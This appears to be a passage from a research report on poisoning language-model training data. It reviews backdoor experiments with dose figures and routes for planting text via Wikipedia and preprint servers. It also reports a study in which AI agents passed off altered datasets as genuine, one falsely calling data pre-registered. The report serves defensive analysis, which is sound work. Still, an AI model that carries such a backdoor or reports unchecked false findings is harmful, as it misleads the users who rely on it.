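| 4B, rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| 1.7B, rare string | 0.0% | – | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

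In every combination the team tried, 250 documents had no effect. The 1.4 percent at 2,500 documents is probably a real effect of the backdoor, since the same tasks produced no harmful commands without the trigger. But it is about 14 prompts in 1,000, from one training run, and the success rate on a single try was only 0.07 percent.

The results between these extremes are erratic. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, and the 1.7-billion model did much better with 50,000 than it did on average with 500,000. Differences between training runs could explain both. The table is good evidence that 250 documents were too few for this attack, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies.

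The two teams' document counts are also hard to compare because the documents differed in length. Those used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and those used by Hu and colleagues about 200. The 250 documents that produced gibberish contained as much text as about 2,100 of the shorter ones, which is close to the number that produced the 1.4 percent. Comparing 250 documents with 500,000 therefore exaggerates the gap, though it is still wide when measured in tokens, at 420,000 against about 100 million.

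Success also depends on how the planted documents are written. Hu and colleagues tested two ways of writing them. For the same amount of text, the ordinary-string attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with the more effective method and 3.2 percent with the other. Any figure for how much text is needed therefore applies only to a particular way of writing the documents.

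### A general shift in beliefs

A shift in beliefs needs no trigger, so it could affect every user who asks about the topic. Besides Citroën and Renault, Graf and colleagues tested two other pairs of rivals, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with a small share of planted text. They then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped names, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's choice. An unbiased model would score about 50 percent.

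The table gives the change in percentage points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Poison rate | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

A hundredth of the highest dose had more than half the highest dose's effect on the pretrained model. With about 40 training tokens per parameter, the lowest rate is roughly 520,000 tokens, about as much text as the 250 documents that produced gibberish. Graf and colleagues drew the text for each experiment from only 40 short passages, so the model saw the same wording many times. Filters that remove duplicates would make this repetition harder to achieve in a real corpus.

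Post-training then removed most of the shift. The remaining shift did not grow with the dose, and with only 20 test comparisons for each pair of rivals, two or three points could be noise. The smallest model kept more of its bias, shifting by 18.6 points before post-training and 7.4 after. The effect on the largest model disappeared (−0.3 points) when the planted passages had no labels marking them as dialogue and so were a little more like ordinary prose.

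Other experiments found more lasting changes. Zhang and colleagues reported that when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, models of up to 7 billion parameters showed a consistent bias even after post-training. Their models were mostly larger than those of Graf and colleagues and went through a different post-training process, and either difference could explain why the results disagree. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied a broader disposition and found that adding positive writing about AI systems to pretraining made models behave better on alignment tests, even after post-training. The experiment increased the share of a whole category of text, which is easy for a developer but not for an outside contributor.

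An attacker might also want simply to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, as the poison rate ε increased. Their results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. In a simple theory, a equals 2. A small dose moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean model is at a smooth minimum of error, the damage grows with the square of that movement. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the harm. Halder and colleagues instead found exponents that were not whole numbers. They show mathematically how rare but informative examples in the training data can push the exponent below 2, which makes small doses more harmful than the simple theory predicts.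 But they used higher poison rates than the backdoor experiments, so their curve is a poor guide to the effect of a few hundred documents.

### From a website to the corpus

All these experiments put the planted text directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it there, and much of it would be lost on the way. Graf and colleagues split the inclusion probability into three factors:

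P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is captured) × P(text survives filtering)

Each factor after the first applies only to text that passed the previous step. The team estimated the factors for comments on ordinary websites as follows.

- They detected comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, which gives 0.034.
- To avoid tampering with live sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages. The program that converts pages to plain text kept 71.9 percent of the replacements, which gives 0.719.
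- They ran the results through Dolma 3's filters. General rules kept 28.8 percent, language filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the remainder. Multiplying the three gives about 0.055.

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have to attempt about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus, and about 380 million pages to get in the half-million documents behind the 92.7 percent result.

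These totals could be too high or too low. The first factor treats every page without comments as a failed attempt. Once a comment is online, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, so an attacker must post far fewer comments than the number of pages in the estimate. But the simulation left out moderators and spam filters, and fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. The team also tested only one developer's filters.

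A larger problem is that the estimate combines two experiments that used texts of very different lengths. Graf and colleagues took the target of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would create a backdoor.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, claims favouring one brand survived in 65.3 percent of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2 percent. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the gibberish, which is used in the attack that needs the fewest documents, but leave most of the text meant to change beliefs.

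The formula used for comments also applies to Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub, but each factor needs a new estimate because text from these sites reaches the corpus by other routes and through different filters.

### What is unknown for frontier models

The most capable commercial models are far larger than the models in these experiments, and no one appears to have publicly replicated the 250-document result at that scale. In 2026 Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues tested attacks with other aims, on models with at most 4 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues note that they studied only a narrow set of backdoors, and leave open whether more complex behaviours would need more planted text.

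For harmful actions, it is still unclear whether the share or the number of planted documents matters. If the number matters, 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each might be enough for a model of any size. If the share matters, planting 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 30 million such documents. Settling this would require repeated runs in which the corpus grows while the number of planted documents stays fixed, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish output. In their low-dose runs, Hu and colleagues changed the model and the corpus together, and tested each combination only once.

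The effect of model size is also uncertain. At a fixed poison rate, the harmful-action backdoor became stronger as models grew, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of their planted bias in post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. The trend for harmful actions is worrying, but extrapolating from 4 billion parameters to a frontier model is a guess.

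The effects of midtraining and of repeating favoured sources remain largely untested. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether planted behaviour would persist differently in midtraining. In their experiments and in *Gaperon*, the model saw each planted document once, so the results cannot show whether one document repeated five times works as well as five separate ones. That could matter a good deal for text in a favoured source such as Wikipedia.

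The planted action was also simple, since the agent only had to reproduce one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether planted text could teach a coding agent to insert a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits. Such a flaw would be harder to spot than a strange command, but it might take much more text to teach.

Frontier developers could answer some of these questions by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and checking which ones survive to the end, as Zhang and colleagues suggested. Gaperon's developers did this at a single dose, with models of up to 24 billion parameters.

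## What could a trusted Wikipedia editor get into a corpus?

Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on an ordinary website has about a 4 percent chance of reaching a training corpus once it is online. A passage in a Wikipedia article at the time of a snapshot has a much better chance, because the Olmo team barely filtered Wikipedia and used about 70 percent of it. An attacker's main problem on Wikipedia is therefore keeping planted text online, and a trusted account is useful mostly if it helps with that.

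### How Wikipedia grants trust

Each language edition of Wikipedia writes most of its own rules and chooses its own officials. The table shows the main levels on the English edition.

| Level | How an editor reaches it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No account | – | Editing most existing articles |
| Autoconfirmed | Usually automatic after 4 days and 10 edits | Publishing new articles directly, editing pages closed to new accounts |
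| Extended confirmed | Automatic after 30 days and 500 edits | Editing pages on some heavily disputed topics |
| Autopatrolled | An administrator grants it | New articles skip the review queue |
| Administrator | Community vote | Deleting and protecting pages, blocking editors |
| Bureaucrat | Community vote | Appointing and removing administrators |
| CheckUser | Appointment by a committee of elected editors | Seeing technical data about accounts, including IP addresses |

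Most Wikipedia edits go live at once, whoever makes them, and are reviewed afterwards, whereas in a software project a maintainer has to accept a stranger's change before it takes effect. Volunteers watch the list of recent changes and the articles they care about, and patrollers work through a queue of new articles. Administrators can also restrict who may edit a page that attracts vandalism.

Even a newcomer can add text to most Wikipedia articles. Editors with a good record face less scrutiny of each edit, and those with higher levels of access have power over other editors. An administrator can block someone who objects to a passage, or lock a page in a preferred version, though other administrators can reverse either decision.

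CheckUsers investigate sockpuppets by comparing accounts' technical traces. Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, rules apply to people rather than accounts, so a blocked person may not return under a new name. But the policy allows some second accounts, for example to keep a contributor's real name away from certain topics, so investigators must show both that one person runs the two accounts and that the person is misusing them.

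English Wikipedia screens CheckUsers more closely than other editors because they see personal data. According to the Arbitration Committee's *2015 CUOS appointments* (2015), candidates that year completed a questionnaire, and the committee then spent about ten days reviewing applications and asking current holders of such rights for their views. Ordinary editors get the benefit of the doubt, as Wikipedia's blocking policy advises administrators to consult others before making a block they are unsure about, and to take special care with beginners, whose mistakes can look like disruption.

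### Edits made just before a snapshot

An attacker with no standing could try to get an edit into a snapshot before anyone reverts it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how often this could work if the attacker knew roughly when each article would be copied.

Carlini and colleagues measured how long editors took to reverse changes to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, without making any edits themselves. About 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these delays and cautious assumptions about timing, they estimated that an attacker could have affected 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents.

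The 6.5 percent figure is the estimated share of malicious edits that would still be in place when the snapshot was taken if someone made one to every article. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that blocks and limits on rapid editing would probably stop an attacker long before that, so one person couldn't realistically corrupt 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia. The figure is more useful as a low estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through. Text that stays up indefinitely is certain to be in the snapshot, so permanence makes each passage at most about 15 times as likely to be included. It also puts the passage into every later snapshot, where more developers could use it.

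Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the way Wikimedia makes snapshots:

- **Random order.** Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker could not predict when a particular article's turn would come. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24 of articles, or roughly 90 percent.
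- **Delay.** Wikimedia could hold the copied text for a while and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change, although the maintainers of six image datasets adopted the paper's remedy for a different attack. Developers should not assume that anyone has held back a Wikipedia snapshot to check it.

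Both changes would help against hurried vandalism by giving reviewers more time, but an extra day makes no difference to text that has already stood for months. The 90 percent figure counts only edits that someone eventually reversed, so it excludes changes nobody noticed. The delay also depends on corrections from trusted moderators, and a successful infiltrator might have become one.

### Text that lasted for years

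False or slanted text has sometimes stayed on Wikipedia for a decade. The table lists five cases of organised or long-running abuse. There is no evidence that anyone involved was trying to influence model training.

| Case | Duration | Scale | How it came to light | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Russian history, Chinese edition | 2012–2022 | Over 200 articles | A novelist checked the sources | Filling gaps and loneliness, by the writer's own account |
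| Promotion of an artist, many editions | Over a decade, to 2025 | Up to 200 accounts, 329 articles | An editor investigated the unusual number of languages | Self-promotion |
| Orangemoody, English edition | Unclear | 381 accounts, over 200 articles | Volunteers investigated | Money |
| Capture of the Croatian edition | At least 2011–2020 | Control of a whole edition | Editors complained publicly for years | Nationalist politics |
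| 2021 bans, Chinese edition | Unclear | 7 people banned, 12 stripped of administrator rights | The Wikimedia Foundation investigated | Pro-Beijing influence, according to the Foundation |

An editor called Zhemao wrote the Russian history. She began by embellishing articles on Chinese history in 2010, then turned to medieval Russia, where she invented uprisings and a silver mine. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to fake support for her work. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award. Her article on Soviet deportations of Chinese people became a "featured article", a mark of quality that editors award after review, and versions of it appeared in English, Arabic and Russian.

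In June 2022 Yifan, a Chinese novelist researching a book, noticed that Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects as Zhemao's Chinese ones were much shorter or did not exist. Russian speakers checked some of her references and found that the cited pages or editions were not real. Wikipedia's reviewers had checked for sources and plagiarism, but not whether obscure foreign books supported the text. Zhemao apologised and explained that she could not read Russian. She said she had run sources through translation software, filled the gaps from imagination, and then had to invent more to support each invention. Volunteers had to go through her edits to more than 300 articles.

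In *The article in the most languages*, an investigation for Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, Grnrchst (2025) traced the promotional campaign for David Woodard, an American artist, to a network of accounts. One account first improved the English edition's coverage of Czech art, then created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages between August 2017 and March 2019. From December 2021 the network created 183 more, each from a new account. Only 6 of the 335 articles about Woodard came from editors unconnected to the network. The network also added his name to at least 93 other English articles, including the one on pliers.

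Grnrchst concluded that Woodard, or someone close to the artist, was behind the network, and a sockpuppet investigation later confirmed links between the main accounts. Several people had seen parts of the pattern earlier. One user questioned the most active account in 2019, and Italian editors deleted their edition's article. But nobody put the evidence together until Woodard had articles in more languages than any country did, so a less ambitious campaign might have lasted longer. Stewards, the volunteers who handle problems across editions, then deleted 235 of the articles, and a month after the full report only 20 remained.

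Orangemoody relied on many accounts and deception more than on a good editing record. According to *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* (2015), the English edition blocked 381 accounts whose owners took money to promote outside interests without disclosing it. The group looked for businesses whose draft articles had been rejected and demanded payment to publish and protect the articles. Some members posed as administrators. The case is therefore poor evidence about earned trust, but it shows that hundreds of linked accounts could operate on the largest edition before its volunteers connected them.

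### When the officials are the problem

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of Croatian Wikipedia administrators, who were responsible for stopping abuse, introduced far-right bias and disinformation from at least 2011 to 2020 and blocked editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist wartime regime, called it a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

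The edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Interviewees in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* recalled that one of these administrators was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat, and so decided who else became an administrator. Positions went to friends, and the group settled its views in private chats before presenting them in public. A steward told the researchers that the group had also installed two CheckUsers, who were responsible for investigating suspected sockpuppets, and that one of them later fabricated data to defend himself.

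Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, dates editors' complaints about the abuse from about 2007 and news reports from 2010. The process for settling disputes across Wikimedia's projects failed to resolve the problem, and editors from across those projects banned the group's leader only in November 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, commissioned an outside expert to examine the case, who found a "significant weakness" in how both the Foundation and the wider community governed the projects, as quoted by Smallbones. Unlike the xz backdoor, which was hard to find, the abuse in Croatia was easy to identify, but removing the leader took about 13 years from the first complaints.

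Some of the slanted text almost certainly reached a language model. Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual BERT, an early Google model, was trained entirely on the 104 largest language editions of Wikipedia. The Croatian edition was among them, and Google released the model in 2018, during the capture. It is unclear whether the text noticeably affected what the model learned.

The Foundation itself banned seven users of the Chinese edition and removed administrator rights from twelve in September 2021, according to Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021). The decision followed a dispute between mainland and Hong Kong editors over articles on the 2019 protests. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports that the investigation concerned an unrecognised group of almost 300 users. Maggie Dennis,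 a vice president of the Foundation, described infiltration of elected bodies and of positions with access to personal data. She also said some users had been physically harmed but gave no details.

Dennis told Fast Company that a months-long investigation had found veteran editors "coordinating to bias the encyclopedia and bias positions of authority". She said this included interference in administrator elections. Most of the public evidence comes from the Foundation, which had reason to protect the people who had spoken to it, so outsiders cannot easily check how organised the group was or who directed it.

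The Foundation was also worried about the risk to honest editors. *Wikipedia bans seven Chinese editors* (2021) quotes a letter from Dennis describing people at risk from outside groups because they are "already trusted insiders". An attacker who can threaten a real administrator doesn't need to spend years becoming one. Checks on the administrator's past conduct would not reveal the coercion, because that conduct was genuine.

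### How much does standing help?

Planted text can last for years even when it doesn't come from a trusted editor. In May 2005 someone without an account spent eleven minutes on English Wikipedia and created a two-sentence article about an invented Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens. The article cited no sources, but it stayed up for almost ten years because hardly anyone had a reason to read it.

An editor's standing made more difference in writing a great deal or defending a disputed passage, neither of which a newcomer could have done for long. Zhemao's reputation helped more than 200 articles go unchallenged and put one of them in front of readers as an example of good work. The Croatian administrators kept a false description of Jasenovac in place for years despite objections from historians and other editors.

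In the poisoning experiments, the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish contained as much text as roughly 700 Wikipedia articles of the average length in Olmo's data. Zhemao wrote fewer articles than that, but many were much longer, and one was close to the length of a novel. So one determined editor can probably place a comparable amount of text, though Wikipedia's editors would delete gibberish on sight.

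The text that taught an agent to run a harmful command would fill some 167,000 average articles, more than three-quarters of the number in Croatian Wikipedia. No known individual has come close to planting that much. Text meant to shift beliefs would look more natural in an encyclopedia, and a prolific editor could add the smallest amount that worked in Graf and colleagues' experiments. But their corpus was only about a hundredth the size of Olmo's.

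### Large and small editions

Small editions have fewer people to notice a bad edit. One interviewee in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, who had led a project against climate change denial across several editions, said Wikipedia's defences against disinformation work well but need a lot of editors. The interviewee added that little-read articles on the English edition also have too few. The Woodard network moved towards small editions once it had covered most of the large ones. A contributor to the edition in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, told Grnrchst of feeling "hope and joy" when a sockpuppet account appeared to be another native speaker joining.

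The pattern is similar but less consistent for the snapshot attack. Carlini and colleagues repeated their calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent of documents, with a median of 8.2 percent. This was mainly because smaller editions' snapshots are more predictable, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully their editors review changes. For some small editions, including Slovak and Slovenian, the method could produce only very low estimates.

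The number of editors also doesn't explain why the Croatian edition was captured. The table uses figures from Kharazian and colleagues for four editions in closely related languages. The editor counts are monthly averages since 2016, so they cover years during and after the capture.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 11,400 |
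| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 2,100 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 2,000 |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 1,200 |

Croatian Wikipedia, the captured edition, had the fewest articles per editor. The Serbo-Croatian edition had almost ten times as many per editor but was not captured, which interviewees attributed to its small readership and the lack of a national story to fight over. Serbian Wikipedia was as tempting a target as Croatian Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* attributes its resilience partly to its founders' willingness to share administrative powers. One founder recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat.

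Jia Tan would have qualified for both posts within six months of the first xz patch. But the Serbian policy also created a large, politically mixed group of officials who could overrule one another, while a few friends controlled every appointment on the Croatian edition. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 15 interviews, many about events more than a decade earlier, and a comparison of two main cases. That isn't enough to show that more open appointments would have saved the Croatian edition.

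Carlini and colleagues point out that multilingual datasets often rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do. An article planted in a small language's edition is a tiny part of the whole corpus, but it may be a noticeable part of the training data in that language.

### AI-written articles

Both Zhemao and the Woodard network used machine translation to write about subjects or in languages they did not know. Current language models make this much easier, and their prose contains fewer of the mistakes that once exposed such articles. When the Woodard article first appeared in the Polish edition, editors recognised it as gobbledygook and moved it out of the encyclopedia. They would be less likely to notice a fluent version.

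Wikipedia's reviewers already face more of this material. In August 2025 the English edition began allowing administrators to delete an article without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that a language model had written it and nobody had checked it. Typical signs are references that do not exist and leftover remarks to the person who requested the text. The rule saves time on careless submissions but does little against a patient editor, who would remove such signs before publishing.

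Language models could also help reviewers check whether cited sources support an article's text, which nobody did with the Russian books cited in Zhemao's articles. A model can compare a claim with its source in seconds, in many languages. But it needs access to the source, and someone would still have to find copies of many of the obscure printed books that Zhemao cited.

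## How well do preprint servers know their authors?

Unlike Wikipedia, preprint servers screen each paper before posting it and list its authors' names. The screening is quick, though, and mostly checks whether the paper belongs on the server. Readers have to judge for themselves whether its claims are true, so a good record helps an author get papers posted but doesn't lead anyone to check the next one more closely.

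### What the servers check

arXiv holds nearly three million manuscripts, mainly in computing, physics and mathematics. Volunteer moderators decide whether a submission suits the field, and may reject it or move it to another category. They do not carry out peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to examine a paper before accepting it.

arXiv also checks the author. Someone posting in a subject area for the first time may need an endorsement from an established author in that area. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers, which varies by subject, and arXiv aims for a level that most scientists reach after a few active years. It counts only papers submitted between three months and five years earlier. An endorser should know the person or look at the paper, but doesn't have to read it closely or verify the results. One endorsement is enough for a subject area,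 and readers never learn who gave it.

Two other signs of identity are weaker. An institutional email address shows that a university or laboratory gave someone an account. ORCID, a free registry, gives each researcher a number that stays the same across journals and name changes. The number helps distinguish two authors called J. Smith, but anyone can register, so it does not by itself show that an author is a real person.

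bioRxiv, a server for biology, runs basic safety checks and plagiarism software on every submission but does not ask an established author to vouch for a newcomer. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped accepting papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, apart from some empirical social research. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. A ban on a topic stops trusted and unknown authors alike, but it also turns away a lot of sound work.

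### arXiv's new rules

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The most recent batch led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Within a year, arXiv tightened its rules four times.

| Date | Rule | Problem | Effect on an author with a sound record |
|---|---|---|---|
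| 31 October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science need prior peer review | A flood of quickly written surveys | Adds an outside check for these kinds of paper |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address is no longer enough for a first submission | Fraudulent papers | None in sections where the author has already posted |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output | Careless use of AI | Little, unless the author is careless too |
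| 1 October 2026 | Two submissions a month for each submitter | Too many papers for the moderators | Slows bulk posting |

The first rule, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), covers papers that survey a field or argue for a position. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The Decoder points out that the rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers. arXiv may extend it to other fields if they have the same problem.

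The January rule does the most to keep strangers out. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that an email address from a reputable institution had previously been enough for a first submission. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent papers. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, automatic endorsement in mathematics requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. An infiltrator who has really worked in the field could meet both conditions. An endorser also cannot know what the new author will post in three years. Lasse Collin had the same difficulty when he proposed Jia Tan as a maintainer for the Linux kernel's xz code.

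The one-year ban is the only one of the four rules that threatens an established author's standing. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives examples of leftover chatbot text that would trigger it, such as an offer to make further changes or a note telling the author to replace sample figures with real ones. After the year, the author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. But The Next Web notes that the rule will miss plausible false claims and fabricated data, which a patient infiltrator would be likely to submit.

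Boboris calls the October limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) adds that a submitter may have only three papers under consideration at once and that rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide submissions among their members. The limit did not reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October.

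The limit has also drawn criticism from Avasthi, who argues that it ties how quickly science enters the record to the time volunteers can spare, when AI tools can take a researcher from a question to a result in days. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, writes that the debate about protecting the literature has sharpened since the limit was introduced.

A cap of this kind is useful against bulk planting. The 250 documents that made models produce gibberish contained about as much text as 75 average-length arXiv papers, which one submitter would need more than three years to post at two a month. Moderators would reject gibberish anyway. But the cap does not stop an author from adding one false result to an otherwise respectable list of papers.

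### The invented disease

In spring 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how easily a made-up illness could get into chatbots' answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts about it, the first on 16 March, and two papers on Preprints.org, on 26 April and 6 May.

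The papers contained many clues that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the author's university and city do not exist. The acknowledgements included colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contained an explicit statement that it was made up. Preprints.org still posted both papers. The fictional authors had no earlier work or standing, so the case shows how little trust an author needed to post a false paper on that server. arXiv would probably have been harder to get past, since someone at a non-existent university would have needed a real author's endorsement.

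Chatbots quickly repeated the claim. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others described only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease, chatbots first suggested better-known conditions, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

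The chatbots' early answers about bixonimania almost certainly came from searching the web, although Osmanovic Thunström presented the experiment as a demonstration of how training data works, starting with Common Crawl. The chatbots were describing bixonimania within about six weeks of the first blog post, and a developer needs months to collect a corpus, train a model on it and release the model. Any answer from before 26 April must have come from the blog posts, because neither preprint was online yet.

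The source of later answers is less clear. A model released in 2025 could have learned about bixonimania in training, found it through search, or both. Testers could distinguish training from search by turning search off and asking models whose training data ended before and after spring 2024. Neither Feltman's interview nor Smithsonian magazine's account describes such a test. The fix depends on the source, because search results can change as soon as a page comes down, while a trained model keeps what it has learned until someone trains it further or replaces it.

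The fake preprints then entered the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes. In one sentence of their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the fakes. The paper appeared on 27 November 2024 in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. arXiv now requires peer review for computer science surveys, but Cureus's peer review let through a reference that a glance at the cited paper would have exposed as fake.

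Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but the published accounts give no measurements from before and after the citation. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. Nature published its report on 7 April. Tangermann confirms in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both preprints have since been removed, about two years after they were posted.

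### Planted datasets and honest authors

An author can also post a false finding to a preprint server without knowing it is false. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested one way this might happen. They altered copies of public datasets, added misleading descriptions, and asked AI agents to research related questions. The agents were not trained on the altered data but found it while searching for evidence.

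The experiment covered five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars. For each topic, the team made two altered datasets that pointed to opposite conclusions and put one online at a time. One researcher altered the data while another independently wrote the prompts, none of which mentioned a dataset. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) each received three prompts per topic, ranging from a neutral one-line request to a detailed call for critical analysis. The team ran each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

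The agents downloaded the altered data in 84 percent of runs. In 49.6 percent, the final report included false results from it without any caveat. Gemini did this most often, at 62 percent, followed by Claude at 55 and Codex at 31. Agents flagged a problem in only 6 percent of runs, and usually attributed it to an honest mistake. In one run, an agent described the altered dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their plan in advance, although there was no such claim in the description. Other agents accepted the altered version and criticised the genuine one.

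A more critical prompt reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61 to 27 percent, partly because agents downloaded the altered dataset less often. When they did download it, they were no better at recognising that it had been altered. The two opposite conclusions were about equally easy to produce, so the agents were not simply accepting what they already believed.

The study may overstate how often this would happen in practice. To keep false data off the public web, the researchers stored it in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, and gave the agents a search tool that covered those repositories. They also told the agents to try this tool before searching elsewhere. All five topics come from social or technical debates with contested evidence, and an agent might be harder to mislead about well-established physics.

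Popularity was a poor sign of quality. Gyevnár and colleagues note that all four platforms except GitHub include the owner's own downloads in a dataset's count. A high count therefore does not show that anyone else has used the data. Fake accounts can also distort other signs of approval, such as stars and upvotes.

The team then tried two defences, again over 450 runs. In one, it told the agent to act as a rigorous and sceptical scientist. In the other, it added an audit in which the agent looked for papers citing each dataset, checked its popularity, ran simple statistical tests, compared it with related data, and considered whether someone had manipulated it.

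| Condition | Agent used the altered data | Attack succeeded, fully or partly | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Sceptical scientist | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Sceptical scientist and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, no run ended in an unqualified false report, compared with 16.7 percent for the sceptical scientist alone. The remaining 8.7 percent were partial successes, in which the agent used the false results but added caveats or noticed errors. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical oddities, while popularity was a much weaker predictor. The audit also advised against genuine datasets in three cases. It worked well against these alterations, but the researchers did not test it against someone who knew which checks to expect.

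Endorsement and identity checks can't help when a scientist unknowingly posts one of the false reports, because the scientist has a real institution and a real record. The experiment ended with the agents' reports, however, so it did not show how many scientists would have noticed the problem before posting. Companies have used respectable authors to similar effect for decades. Gyevnár and colleagues describe cases in which staff or hired writers drafted papers and the company recruited established academics to appear as authors. The academics' credentials were genuine, and readers did not know who had paid for the work.

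### Why a false preprint is hard to recall

A preprint can reach a training corpus by several paths. In Olmo's data, a paper could appear as both LaTeX and a PDF, and its abstract may also be on web pages that Common Crawl copies. If the paper attracts attention, other texts will repeat its claim in different words, as the Cureus paper did with bixonimania. Filters that remove near-copies may catch a second copy of the preprint, but they will not catch the same claim in a different paper.

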